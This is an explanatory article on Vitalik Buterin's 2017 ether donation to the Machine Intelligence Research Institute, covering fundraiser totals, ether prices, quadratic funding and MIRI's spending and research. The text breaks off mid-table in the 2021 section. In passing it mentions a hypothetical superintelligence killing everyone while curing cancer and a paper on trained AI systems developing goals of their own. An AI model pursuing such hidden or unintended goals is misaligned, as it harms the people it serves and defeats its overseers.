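# Vitalik Buterin's Ether donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

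## What did Buterin give MIRI in December 2017?

In December 2017 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth $763,970. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000, that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. The gift was the largest in MIRI's 2017 year-end fundraiser, which raised about $2.5 million. According to MIRI, it was the third-largest single contribution the institute had received until then.

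### MIRI in 2017

Buterin's gift equalled a little more than a third of MIRI's spending in 2017. MIRI spent just under $2.1 million that year, according to a review it finished in late 2018. When it opened the fundraiser, it had expected to spend about $1.9 million (MIRI, 2017).

A major part of its research was agent foundations, mathematical work on how an agent that is part of its world should reason and decide. Standard models of decision-making draw a sharp line between an agent and its environment: the agent sits outside, observes, and picks an action. A real AI system runs on hardware inside the world it is trying to predict, and there the line breaks down. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, sorted the resulting problems into four groups:

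- decision theory, which includes the question of what it means to ask "what if I acted otherwise?" when the agent's own workings are part of the environment;
- world-models, or how a system can represent a world that contains the system itself;
- robust delegation, or how to hand a task to another agent, such as a successor system, and trust it to keep to the intended goals;
- subsystem alignment, or how to stop processes inside an AI system from pursuing goals of their own.

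This work had doubters, including some of MIRI's funders. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which was MIRI's largest institutional funder at the time, had recommended $500,000 for MIRI in 2016 despite strong reservations about the research agenda. Its staff also found the technical quality of the research hard to evaluate. In 2017 it nonetheless raised its support to $3.75 million over three years.

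### Buterin before the gift

Buterin, a Russian-born Canadian programmer and writer, was 23 when he donated, based on the birth date of January 31, 1994 in *Vitalik Buterin*, a short biographical entry on the EA Forum. Ethereum, like Bitcoin, keeps a shared ledger of who owns what across many computers. It adds smart contracts, which are programs that run on the ledger and move money according to fixed rules. Ethereum's success had probably made him a billionaire by age 23, according to Wiblin and Harris (2019) in *Vitalik Buterin on effective altruism, better ways to fund public goods*, a podcast interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

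Buterin had been reading work from MIRI's circle for some years. *Superrationality and DAOs* (Buterin, 2015) borrows a thought experiment from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, in which humanity and an AI that cares only about paperclips compete for a substance that can either cure a fatal disease or be made into paperclips. If both sides cooperate, humanity saves two billion lives and the AI gains two paperclips. If both grab what they can, humanity saves only one billion lives and the AI gains only one paperclip. Yet each side does better by grabbing, whatever the other does.

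This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and Buterin was interested in how to escape it. People who can partly read one another's intentions can choose to cooperate only with those who will cooperate in return, an idea called superrationality. He suggested that a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), whose rules are public code on a blockchain, would be easier to read than an ordinary company. The AI in the story was only an illustration. Buterin took no position in the post on whether real AI systems would be dangerous, and he opened by warning that the post contained "crazy ideas" he was not certain of.

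Buterin addressed AI risk directly in a July 2016 essay, urging cryptoeconomics researchers and existential-risk researchers to listen to each other more. Cryptoeconomics is the design of incentives that keep systems such as blockchains working as intended, and existential risks are those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He argued that both fields face the same underlying problem of how to control a complex and very smart system with a simple one that is hard to change once it exists. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, commented on a draft.

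Buterin's AI example was a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer, which might conclude that killing everyone is the most reliable method. If that were forbidden, it might freeze everyone instead. His blockchain example was the collapse, only weeks earlier, of The DAO, an investment vehicle on Ethereum that had raised more than $150 million, as CoinDesk's *What DAO?* (2017) recounted. Its developers intended one of its functions for a specific use, but their code allowed something else.

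In an essay, Buterin wrote that he thought AI safety and cryptoeconomics could learn from each other. Blockchain designers were learning to build in delays that give people time to stop a harmful action, and to prove mathematically that a program cannot take certain steps before a set time has passed. AI safety researchers had studied decision theories for agents that commit to running particular source code, and he thought these might suit DAOs. He compared the two problems without claiming they were equally hard. In AI safety, agents with an IQ of 150 try to control agents with an IQ of 6,000, while in cryptoeconomics, agents with an IQ of 5 try to control agents with an IQ of 150. The essay did not mention MIRI or estimate how likely an AI catastrophe was.

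The clear overlap with MIRI's decision theory research makes MIRI an unsurprising choice for Buterin, but this is an inference. On the available record, he gave no public reason for the donation at the time, and MIRI's announcement contains no statement from him.

Buterin came closest to giving a reason for the donation some twenty months later, in the interview with Wiblin and Harris. He named MIRI as one of his "big four" charities, along with the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveDirectly (which sends cash to poor households) and the SENS Research Foundation (which works on life extension). MIRI was the only recipient he could recall in AI risk research. He said that once he had decided he cared about these causes, giving to them was a "no-brainer". But the remark covered all four charities, so it explains his readiness to give better than his choice of MIRI.

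Buterin thought a superintelligent AI could plausibly kill everyone while solving some other problem, without registering that people would object, and he considered this worth worrying about. He was glad that a group was already studying the risk, because more people would eventually become concerned and would then have research to build on. He favoured hedging between research methods. He saw value in formal work like MIRI's, but pointed out that it tends to assume AI systems with well-defined goals, while future systems might instead grow out of language models such as GPT-2. He did not claim to have assessed MIRI closely. He said his biggest difficulty as a donor was that outsiders struggle to tell serious projects from overexcited ones, and he noted that "even MIRI has its fair share of critics". Open Philanthropy's staff, who evaluate research for a living, had reported much the same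 difficulty.

### The fundraiser

MIRI launched its campaign on December 1. MIRI (2017) also posted a version of the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a comment gives that as the original date. It built its targets around runway, meaning how long an organisation can keep operating on its reserves at its planned rate of spending. MIRI wanted a year and a half of runway going into 2019, where in earlier years it had aimed for one year. It assumed that about a third of the donations it would receive before 2019, leaving aside Open Philanthropy's grant, would come during this campaign. From this it derived three targets:

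- $625,000 would let MIRI follow its hiring plan in 2018, but it would probably have to slow or halt its growth in 2019.
- $850,000 would put it on track to fund the full two-year plan, which would roughly double the research staff.
- $1.25 million would preserve the year and a half of runway even if hiring went a good deal faster than expected, and would leave room for higher salaries for the best candidates.

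MIRI left large one-off gifts out of these sums because it thought it "unwise to bank on unpredictable windfalls". It told long-time supporters that its reserves were more solid than in the past, so this might be a better year than usual to consider funding other projects, although it knew of none where it thought extra money would do more good.

MIRI had met its first fundraising target by mid-December. Its *End-of-the-year matching challenge!* (2017) put the total at $697,638 from 137 donors. It also announced that three professional poker players, Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley, would match donations to MIRI and nine other organisations dollar for dollar, in partnership with the fundraising group Raising for Effective Giving. Donors could give through the challenge's website, or give to MIRI directly and send in the receipt. The sponsors first set an overall limit of $1 million,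 which later rose to $2 million, and MIRI's share was capped at $300,000. The *EA Newsletter (2018)*, which counted the poker player Fedor Holz as a fourth sponsor, reported that the challenge raised $4.5 million, half of it matching money.

On December 27, MIRI announced that it had passed its third and final target and reached the matching cap. Donations still counted towards the total through December 31.

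### The amount

In January 2018, MIRI reported a final total of $2,504,625 from 358 donors, twice the top target. The table follows MIRI's breakdown, but the last row and the percentages are calculated from its figures.

| Source | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin | $763,970 | 30.5% |
| Christian Calderon, a cryptocurrency enthusiast | $367,575 | 14.7% |
| Poker players' match | $300,000 | 12.0% |
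| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $100,000 | 4.0% |
| Marius van Voorden, an early bitcoin investor | $59,251 | 2.4% |
| 42 donors of $5,000–$50,000 | $631,595 | 25.2% |
| 75 donors of $500–$5,000 | $113,556 | 4.5% |
| Everything else | $168,678 | 6.7% |

Buterin's ether thus made up about 30% of the total. The campaign would have passed its top target without it, since the other contributions came to $1,740,655, about $490,000 above that target. His gift gave MIRI money beyond anything it had planned for, a kind of windfall it had deliberately left out of its calculations.

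MIRI had received only two larger contributions, both earlier in 2017. It received a $1.25 million instalment of Open Philanthropy's grant in October and a $1.01 million ether donation from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor in May. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) treats that investor and Buterin as different people.

MIRI's accounts of the campaign differ slightly. In its later review of the year, MIRI listed Buterin's gift as $764,970, exactly $1,000 more than the $763,970 it reported in January. It did not explain the change, which could be a one-digit typo. The same review lists the poker players' match as $295,899 instead of $300,000, and MIRI gave the number of donors as 341 in a newsletter and 358 in its closing post. The January figure for Buterin's gift is preferable because it comes from the announcement closest to the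 event.

### The date and the number of ether

MIRI wrote only that the gift came "toward the very end of the fundraiser", without giving a date. That wording suggests the last days of December, probably after the December 27 update. If so, the gift attracted no matching money, because other donors had already used up MIRI's $300,000 in matching funds.

MIRI's closing post also did not state how many ether Buterin sent, or whether the dollar value was the market price on arrival or the proceeds of a sale. The number can be estimated from market prices. According to CoinDesk, ether peaked above $800 on December 19 and was still above $700 at the end of the year. Official Data, a website of historical prices, lists $772.64 for January 1, 2018. This fits CoinDesk's account, but the site should be used with some caution because it lists $320.88 for the start of 2017, when ether traded at little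 more than $8 according to CoinDesk. The gift would have been about 1,090 ether at $700 each, or about 990 at $772.64. A round 1,000 ether would imply a price of $763.97, which is within that range, but this is a guess from the arithmetic and MIRI has not confirmed it.

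## How much did the cryptocurrency boom matter, and did Buterin give again in 2018?

The cryptocurrency boom accounts for most of the dollar value of Buterin's 2017 gift and for most of the jump in MIRI's income that year. MIRI has not announced any 2018 gift from him, and a large one is unlikely given its figures. But his total on MIRI's list of contributors includes about $269,000 not covered by any known announcement, and he may have given part of it in 2018.

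### Ether's price

Buterin probably sent MIRI about 1,000 ether in December 2017. The table shows what that amount was worth at different times. The 2017 prices come from CoinDesk, and the 2018 prices are approximate market prices. The 2021 price is derived from MIRI's valuation of the 1,050 ether Buterin gave it that May.

| Date | Price of one ether | Value of 1,000 ether |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2017 | a little over $8 | about $8,000 |
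| Late December 2017 | over $700 | over $700,000 |
| Peak in mid-January 2018 | about $1,400 | about $1.4 million |
| December 2018 | about $103 | about $103,000 |
| May 2021 | about $4,170 | about $4.2 million |

If Buterin had waited a year, the same ether would have been worth a little over $100,000, about a seventh of its value when he gave it. The drop doesn't measure MIRI's loss, because MIRI would have lost nothing on any ether it sold on arrival.

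Buterin's two announced gifts probably contained similar amounts of ether, but the 2021 gift was worth almost six times as much in dollars. Most of that difference therefore came from the rise in ether's price.

US tax rules favour donating assets that have risen in price. A donor who has held an asset for more than a year can generally deduct its full market value and pays no capital gains tax on the increase. The deduction counts for the calendar year of the gift, so a donor who wants to reduce the tax bill for a boom year has to give by December 31. Buterin is Canadian, so these rules may not have applied to him.

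### Cryptocurrency in MIRI's income

Cryptocurrency's share of MIRI's fundraiser fell from 66% in 2017 to about 6% in 2018, according to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) and *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review*. Its share of all contributions fell less, from about 42% in 2017 to 23% in 2018, according to MIRI's annual reviews. The dollar amounts in this table for cryptocurrency and for everything else are calculated from those percentages.

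| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundraiser total | $2,504,625 | $951,817 |
| Of which cryptocurrency | about $1.65 million | about $57,000 |
| Of which everything else | about $850,000 | about $895,000 |
| Total for the year | $5,849,500 | just over $5.1 million |
| Of which cryptocurrency | about $2.46 million | about $1.17 million |
| Of which everything else | about $3.4 million | about $3.9 million |

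The fall in cryptocurrency gifts was slightly larger than the whole fall in the fundraiser total. The number of donors fell only from 358 to 348, so the campaign mainly lost large gifts. The comparison is slightly uncertain because the poker players paid their 2017 match in bitcoin, which counted as cryptocurrency, and MIRI does not say what form their 2018 match took.

Four gifts made up nearly all the cryptocurrency in MIRI's annual figure for 2017: $1.01 million from an anonymous ether investor, Buterin's gift, Christian Calderon's bitcoin and the poker players' match. The two percentages for that year are slightly inconsistent, because 66% of the fundraiser plus the anonymous gift in May would come to about $2.66 million, about $200,000 more than 42% of the year's total. MIRI has not explained the gap.

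MIRI was growing even without the boom. Leaving out cryptocurrency, it raised about $3.4 million in 2017, which MIRI put at 1.5 times its 2016 total. About two thirds of that increase matches the growth in Open Philanthropy's support, but MIRI also had 38% more contributors than in 2016. In 2018, cryptocurrency gifts roughly halved, while income from other sources rose again. Without the boom, MIRI would probably still have had a good year in 2017, but not an exceptional one.

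MIRI had received a large cryptocurrency donation before. In 2013, Jed McCaleb, who developed Ripple, gave MIRI a single donation of Ripple's currency that made up 33% of its contributions that year.

The most direct evidence that prices affected donors' decisions comes from the next campaign, which raised $601,120 against a goal of $1 million. According to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*, some donors had told MIRI they were waiting for better ether prices before giving again. MIRI also listed other possible causes of the shortfall, including changes to US tax law, fewer matching offers and its policy of keeping much of its research private, but it did not know how much each had mattered. It added that one to four large donors strongly affected the total each year, and that many of them gave only once or sporadically. With so few large donors, the total could vary widely by chance alone.

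MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) says in a footnote that the institute has historically received substantial support from "crypto-linked donors during boom years", and that the market downturn in late 2025 may have reduced such giving. But large gifts have also come after prices fell. An ether investor gave MIRI $1.02 million in 2018, after the January peak. In January 2026, soon after the downturn, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million. The donor was probably the anonymous ether investor whom MIRI now lists among its largest contributors for 2026.

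### Buterin's total

Buterin's total is $5,411,216 in MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list that MIRI last updated on April 30, 2026. Two announced gifts account for most of it:

- Subtracting the May 2021 gift of $4,378,159 leaves $1,033,057.
- Subtracting the December 2017 gift of $763,970 leaves $269,087.

The remainder almost certainly dates from before the 2021 gift. When MIRI announced that gift, it said Buterin had previously donated "over $1M", which fits the $1,033,057. In a July 2024 copy of the list, MIRI credited him with the same total as in 2026. He still appears under recent contributors, but that heading covers five years, which still included May 2021.

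Some of the $269,000 may not have been Buterin's own money. MIRI's totals include matching funds, which other people or companies add because of a donor's gift, and MIRI does not list them separately.

An older table of donors and recipients helps to date the remainder. Issa Rice, who helped build a public database of donations, posted it on the code-sharing site GitHub on July 14, 2018. The table, in *Playing around with sci-kit learn on donations data* (riceissa, 2018), credits Buterin with donating $802,136 to MIRI, $2.4 million to the SENS Research Foundation and $1 million to GiveDirectly.

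The data probably came from the database, which Rice's *Donations List Website* describes as a project that Vipul Naik created and maintains. The database's MIRI figures probably came from an earlier version of MIRI's own list, because the totals for several other donors, including Calderon and the Thiel Foundation, match the current list to the dollar. If so, the $802,136 may also include matching funds.

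On that reading, about $38,000 of the $269,000 was already on MIRI's list by mid-July 2018 and could date from before or after the December 2017 gift. The other $231,000 or so appeared between the date of Rice's data and May 2021.

MIRI's figures for 2018 leave little room for a gift of $231,000 that year:

- Cryptocurrency brought in only about $57,000 during the 2018 fundraiser, from all donors together.
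- Over the whole year it brought in about $1.17 million. The anonymous investor's $1.02 million leaves about $150,000 for everyone else, or less than $200,000 even allowing for rounding. This assumes that MIRI counted the investor's gift as cryptocurrency, which seems likely because there would otherwise be more than $1 million in cryptocurrency gifts missing from its account of the year.
- MIRI listed the year's notable gifts and grants, including one as small as $115,000, and did not name Buterin. A large gift in dollars would probably have appeared there.

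A single gift of that size could not have come during the December 2019 fundraiser, when MIRI received no donation over $100,000. The money could have come at another time between mid-2018 and May 2021, or as several smaller gifts. Timelines' detailed *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists gifts from Buterin only in December 2017 and May 2021, but it may omit smaller ones. He may therefore have given MIRI a modest sum in 2018, but there is no positive evidence that he did.

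### The anonymous ether investors

Several of MIRI's other large donors also made money from ether. The one most likely to be confused with Buterin gave $1.02 million in 2018. MIRI attributed that gift to "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2", who was based in Canada and gave through a tax-advantaged fund for Canadian donors. Buterin is also Canadian, but MIRI lists him separately from its anonymous donors, and the part of his credited total that known gifts don't account for is far less than $1.02 million.

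MIRI has given conflicting accounts of which anonymous investor gave again in 2021. That donor sent 3,001 MKR, a token used to govern the lending system MakerDAO, and MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. In its announcement, MIRI identified the donor as the person who had given $1.01 million in ether in 2017. But MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* attributes the 2018 and 2021 gifts to one investor and the 2017 gift to a different one. That version was on MIRI's website by November 2024.

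The 2017 and 2018 gifts were almost the same size, so either could easily have been mistaken for the other. The announcement was made closer to the event, but the later version has stayed in place for years, and nothing else MIRI has published shows which is right. In both versions, the 2021 donor was not Buterin, whose own gift MIRI announced in the same post.

### The 2018 fundraiser and quadratic funding

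The 2018 campaign began on November 26. MIRI (2018) had already raised about $4.3 million that year and expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019, so it set its main target at $500,000 to cover the difference. A second target of $1.2 million would have supported faster growth. The campaign raised $951,817, passing the first target but not the second.

Matching funds made up about 37% of the total. The largest part was $229,000 from another poker players' challenge, and donors' employers added more than $62,000. On Giving Tuesday, November 27, donors also competed for a $7 million matching pool from Facebook and PayPal. The pool ran out within 16 seconds, by which time eleven MIRI donors had given $40,072.

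Buterin was indirectly involved in another of these campaigns. WeTrust, a blockchain company, ran an ether donation-matching event for MIRI and 17 other nonprofits. According to MIRI, this was the first time that a rule Buterin had devised with Glen Weyl and Zoë Hitzig was used for nonprofits. They called their model Liberal Radicalism, and the rule is now usually known as quadratic funding. In its account, MIRI does not name Buterin as an organiser or donor.

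Ordinary matching depends on how much money a charity raises. Quadratic funding also depends on how many people give. If donors give a charity the amounts c₁, c₂, … cₙ, its total funding F, including the match, is:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The match is F minus what the donors gave. If the matching pool is too small to pay every match in full, the organisers can scale all the matches down by the same proportion. In this example, three charities each raise $100 and share a matching pool of $100.

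| Charity | Donations | F | Full match | Share of the $100 pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | four of $25 | $400 | $300 | $75 |
| B | two of $50 | $200 | $100 | $25 |
| C | one of $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |

The rule is meant to correct for people's tendency to give too little to public goods, which benefit many people at once. They give too little because each donor pays the full cost of a gift but receives only a small part of the benefit. Under the formula, an extra dollar from donor i raises the charity's funding by (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)/√cᵢ dollars. That is $1 for a lone donor and $4 for one of four equal donors.

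Each donor who considers only their own benefit will keep giving until one more dollar of funding is worth √cᵢ/(√c₁ + … + √cₙ) to them. These fractions add up to 1 across donors, so the last dollar of funding brings the group one dollar of benefit, which means funding is at the efficient level.

The result depends on a pool large enough to pay every match in full and on donors who act independently. It also fails if one person can pose as several donors. In the example, charity C's single donor could split the $100 among four accounts and qualify for the same match as charity A.

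MIRI won the WeTrust event with 64 qualifying donations totalling 147.751 ether. The runner-up, the Lupus Foundation, received 22 donations totalling 23.851 ether. MIRI received more than 91% of the matching pool, and its ether from the campaign, including the match, was worth more than $31,000. The donations were worth about $15,000 at about $103 an ether, so the match roughly doubled them. If MIRI counted the $31,000 in its fundraiser total, it made up more than half of the roughly $57,000 the fundraiser received in cryptocurrency.

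The result is broadly what the formula predicts, although WeTrust may have used a variant, and MIRI's supporters spent some time trying to work out how its version operated. If everyone who gave to the same charity had given the same amount, the formula would have given MIRI about 95% of the combined match money for MIRI and the Lupus Foundation. A match based only on the amounts raised would have given it 86%. MIRI had more donors and raised more money, so it would have received most of the pool under either rule.

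Other groups later adopted the method. Gitcoin's *Radical Results* covers a $25,000 matching fund for 25 Ethereum infrastructure projects. The Tor Project's *Funding internet freedom together* describes a round for internet-freedom projects in which a minimum payment of $5,000 ensured that less visible projects also received support.

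## How did MIRI use the money?

There is no known record of Buterin earmarking his gift for a particular use, so it can be traced only as part of MIRI's general funds. MIRI announced the gift without mentioning any restriction. MIRI saved most of its 2017 income, then spent far more in 2018 and 2019 than it had planned, with much of the spending going to recruiting, salaries and a new office. Buterin's gift would have covered about two and a half months of MIRI's 2018 spending.

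### The plan

In December 2017, MIRI aimed to hire around ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers. It expected its budget to rise from roughly $1.9 million in 2017 to $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. It had earlier aimed to grow slowly to a budget of $3–4 million a year and then stay at 13 to 17 research staff.

MIRI thought it could grow faster because it was starting new lines of research that involved writing software and running experiments. Good engineers were easier to find than people suited to its mathematical work, who had to work very independently and share MIRI's sense of which problems mattered.

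MIRI expected that, without the fundraiser, its reserves and the next instalment of Open Philanthropy's grant would leave it with about nine months of runway at the start of 2019. It also said that if its funding grew tenfold, well beyond its targets, it would pay for trial periods and recruit more widely. Once more money could no longer speed up hiring, it would probably start separate projects on AI risk.

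### Spending and hiring

MIRI spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, about $950,000 more than planned. MIRI gave amounts for some of the extra spending:

- About $300,000 went on securing, renovating and fitting out a new office.
- About $170,000 went on nine research interns, who stayed for an average of two and a half months each.
- Another $54,000 went on grants to two people who were retraining for work on AI safety.

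Buterin's gift probably didn't pay for the retraining grants, because Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $150,000 specifically for that programme. The three amounts add up to a little over half of the overspend. Most of the remaining extra spending on programmes went on workshops, but MIRI didn't give a total for them. Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a copy of MIRI's 2018 tax return, lists $273,568 for conferences and meetings, which probably includes much of the workshops' cost.

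MIRI ran eight AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops in 2018. It paid all the expenses of attendees, who were programmers and computer scientists who wanted to start thinking about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. One participant from that year joined MIRI full-time and four became interns. MIRI thought about ten more had a good chance of joining within a year, and several others went to work for other AI safety organisations.

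The office cost more than expected, partly because MIRI paid to hold it before moving in. The best space MIRI could find in Berkeley was available from November 2018, but it could not move in until January 2019. The space was also very open, which added to the cost because MIRI wanted rooms where researchers could work without distraction. MIRI believed that on its original budget it would almost certainly have ended up somewhere much worse.

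MIRI also raised salaries for some existing staff, who had asked for low pay to keep the institute's costs down. It became more willing to pay market rates for senior people, and gave Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, as an example. According to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which collects the institute's tax returns, Kmett earned $221,795 from MIRI in 2018 and $428,513 in 2019. The next-highest salary on the 2019 return was $147,697. MIRI's total spending on salaries and benefits rose from $1.39 million in 2017 to $2.26 million in 2018.

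Hiring went more slowly than spending. Three researchers joined in 2018: Kmett, Ben Weinstein-Raun and James Payor. By December 2019, eight had joined, according to MIRI (2019), and a ninth was due to start in February 2020. That would bring the research team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial.

MIRI spent around $6 million in 2019, instead of the $3.5 million it originally planned. Over the two years, it spent about 55% more than planned and hired slightly fewer researchers. These figures are a poor measure of what each hire cost, since the money also paid for raises, offices and workshops that helped other organisations recruit. But they suggest that a shortage of suitable people held MIRI back at least as much as a shortage of money.

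### Reserves

The figures below come from MIRI's Forms 990, the annual financial returns of US nonprofits. Net assets are what an organisation owns minus what it owes. They are only a rough guide to reserves, because they include things like office equipment and money that donors have restricted to particular uses. The last column shows net assets divided by the following year's expenses.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end | Years of spending covered |
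|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.36 million | $1.76 million | $3.10 million | 1.5 |
| 2017 | $5.94 million | $2.12 million | $7.65 million | 2.1 |
| 2018 | $5.71 million | $3.66 million | $8.91 million | 1.5 |
| 2019 | $4.76 million | $6.05 million | $8.62 million | 1.1 |
| 2020 | $7.84 million | $7.72 million | $9.56 million | 1.4 |

MIRI's own figure for 2018 spending is slightly higher than the one on its tax return, partly because accountants spread the cost of renovations over several years.

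In 2017, MIRI spent about 36% of its revenue and saved the rest. Buterin's gift came so late in December that almost all of it must have gone into reserves at first.

From 2018 to 2020, MIRI took in $18.3 million and spent $17.4 million, so new income covered its larger budgets and it did not run down those reserves. The money from 2017 served mainly as a cushion that made it safer for MIRI to take on higher costs. In 2019, MIRI similarly wrote that its reserves gave it the confidence to make salary commitments and stand behind them.

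MIRI's net assets shrank relative to its spending, though. At the end of 2017, they would have covered about two years of spending at the 2018 rate, but at the end of 2019, they would have covered little more than one year at the 2020 rate.

MIRI's posts and tax returns do not show whether it sold Buterin's ether immediately or held it. The timing could have greatly changed how much money MIRI got, since ether lost most of its value during 2018. MIRI lists audit reports for 2017 and 2018, which may show what it did.

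The returns contain one possible hint, but it is too weak to support a conclusion. MIRI's net assets rose by about $729,000 more than its surplus in 2017, and by about $789,000 less than its surplus in 2018. Civic Intelligence shows that the 2018 difference was an unrealised loss, meaning a fall in the value of investments that MIRI still held, but does not show which investments. The 2017 difference is close to the value of Buterin's gift, but this may be a coincidence, since similar calculations give differences of about $1 million in 2019 and $814,000 in 2020.

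### Did MIRI need more money?

The two main arguments against giving more to MIRI in late 2017 were that its research might not be very valuable and that it already had a good deal of money.

Open Philanthropy had made the first argument in the most detail, after a long review in 2016. MIRI chose five of its recent papers and results on agent foundations for the review. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part, and one Open Philanthropy staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one paper was a clear exception. Open Philanthropy compared the combined output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

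Open Philanthropy's advisers also doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have enough time to discuss the work with its researchers. If MIRI was right, their reaction is weak evidence about the quality of the research. Open Philanthropy called its view of the agenda's value tentative. The review came before most of the new research that MIRI wanted to expand in 2018.

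Open Philanthropy had become more favourable to MIRI by October 2017. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its page on its $3.75 million grant, a leading machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance because of its advisers' views, but it now saw a better case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

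Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. There is little sign that private gifts led it to give less, which would have weakened the case for making them. Its $1.25 million instalment covered only a third of MIRI's spending in 2018, and it recommended a further $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

MIRI raised the second argument itself when it suggested that long-time supporters might consider other projects that year. But it also argued that more money would help it grow. It said it had plenty of important work for new researchers and expected the value of extra money to rise roughly in line with the number it could hire. When the campaign ended, MIRI (2018) described the result as a chance to expand the research team more quickly.

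A year later, MIRI believed it had shown that it could turn unexpected money into very valuable work at a reasonable cost, but it said this in an appeal for more donations, so it had an interest in a favourable account. The best evidence for the claim is the workshops, which led to a hire and several internships. However, MIRI missed its hiring goal even though it had much more money than it had planned for.

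Buterin's gift probably made less difference to the basic hiring plan than its size suggests. The other donations had already passed MIRI's highest target, so his money more likely supported the extra spending or the larger reserves.

### What the research produced

The money supported MIRI's research on agent foundations and newer research that relied more on software. MIRI continued to publish much of its agent foundations work but kept the newer work mostly private.

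MIRI described three themes in the newer work: finding entirely new foundations for optimisation, working out which parts of thinking could be made very transparent, and experimenting with some of the deeper alignment problems. The general aim was "deconfusion", which meant finding the concepts needed to think clearly about a problem before trying to solve it. MIRI compared its position to living in a world without calculus and sensing that something was missing.

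The most important public result of 2018 was *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. It presents the four problems of agent foundations as parts of a single difficulty, reasoning well from inside the world. It mainly explains the problem and does not offer a solution.

MIRI described its other public results that year as "interesting (though not groundbreaking)". One was about a prisoner's dilemma in which the players can read each other's source code but must give up some of their payoff to work out what the other will do. This is close to the subject of Buterin's 2015 essay on superrationality. Another was about a version of the tiling problem, the question of how an agent can trust successors that reason much as it does.

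Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, predicted and then scored MIRI's public progress each year. A score of 1 means limited progress, 3 modest and 5 sizable. The scores for 2015 to 2017 come from MIRI's review of 2017, and those for 2018 come from its review of 2018.

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 (predicted) | 2018 (actual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
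| Embedded world-models | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | – | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Other | – | – | – | 2 | 2 |

Public progress was therefore weaker in 2018, while spending was rising. But MIRI warned against using the scores to judge its research as a whole, because it had kept more of its work private than Garrabrant expected. A lower score could mean the research went badly, MIRI published less of it, or both. MIRI stopped making these predictions after 2018 because it could not tell how much it would publish.

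*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others, was better received. It is about subsystem alignment, particularly the risk that training will produce an AI system with goals of its own. Garrabrant considered it as important as *Embedded Agency* for explaining the main difficulties in alignment, and MIRI was pleased with the research it prompted elsewhere. Hubinger had been a MIRI intern and joined the staff in 2019, so the extra money for internships may have contributed to the paper, but MIRI has not made that connection.

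The private work is much harder to assess, because almost all the evidence comes from MIRI. In 2018, MIRI reported "steady and significant" progress, but much more slowly than it wanted, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software. In 2019, its executive director, Nate Soares, again reported steady but slower-than-expected progress. He gave the example of discovering that one branch of mathematics, order theory, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He was disappointed to have spent so much time clearing up his own confusion. He had expected more exciting results by then, but still thought they would come reasonably soon.

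MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. In a late 2024 update, it explained that it had come to believe that alignment research, its own and others', had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It started moving into communications and governance research in 2023 and now argues that governments should work together internationally to suspend frontier AI research.

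This was a harsh verdict on the programme that MIRI had raised money to expand in 2017, but it does not show that the research was worthless. MIRI was asking whether the whole field could solve alignment in time, which is a much harder test than whether a particular project produced useful ideas. Outsiders can judge the published papers, but they have little evidence about the private work beyond MIRI's early optimism and later disappointment.

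## What has Buterin given to reduce AI risk since then?

Buterin made his largest gift related to AI risk in 2021, to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, especially AI. By his account, FLI sold the tokens he gave it for about $500 million, more than a hundred times the value of the ether he gave MIRI in May 2021. He is not known to have given to either organisation since. In March 2026 he publicly criticised FLI's turn towards political campaigning, and he now prefers to fund defensive technology.

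### The May 2021 gifts

Buterin's 1,050 ether, which MIRI valued at $4,378,159, arrived without warning on May 12, 2021. It would have paid for almost seven months of MIRI's work at the 2020 rate. Only Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant and an anonymous investor's gift of MKR tokens had contributed more to MIRI's research. The MKR donor limited MIRI to spending $2.5 million a year until 2025, but MIRI mentioned no such condition on Buterin's ether.

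He sent ether to at least two other nonprofits at about the same time. The values below use MIRI's price of about $4,170 per ether.

| Recipient | Ether | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
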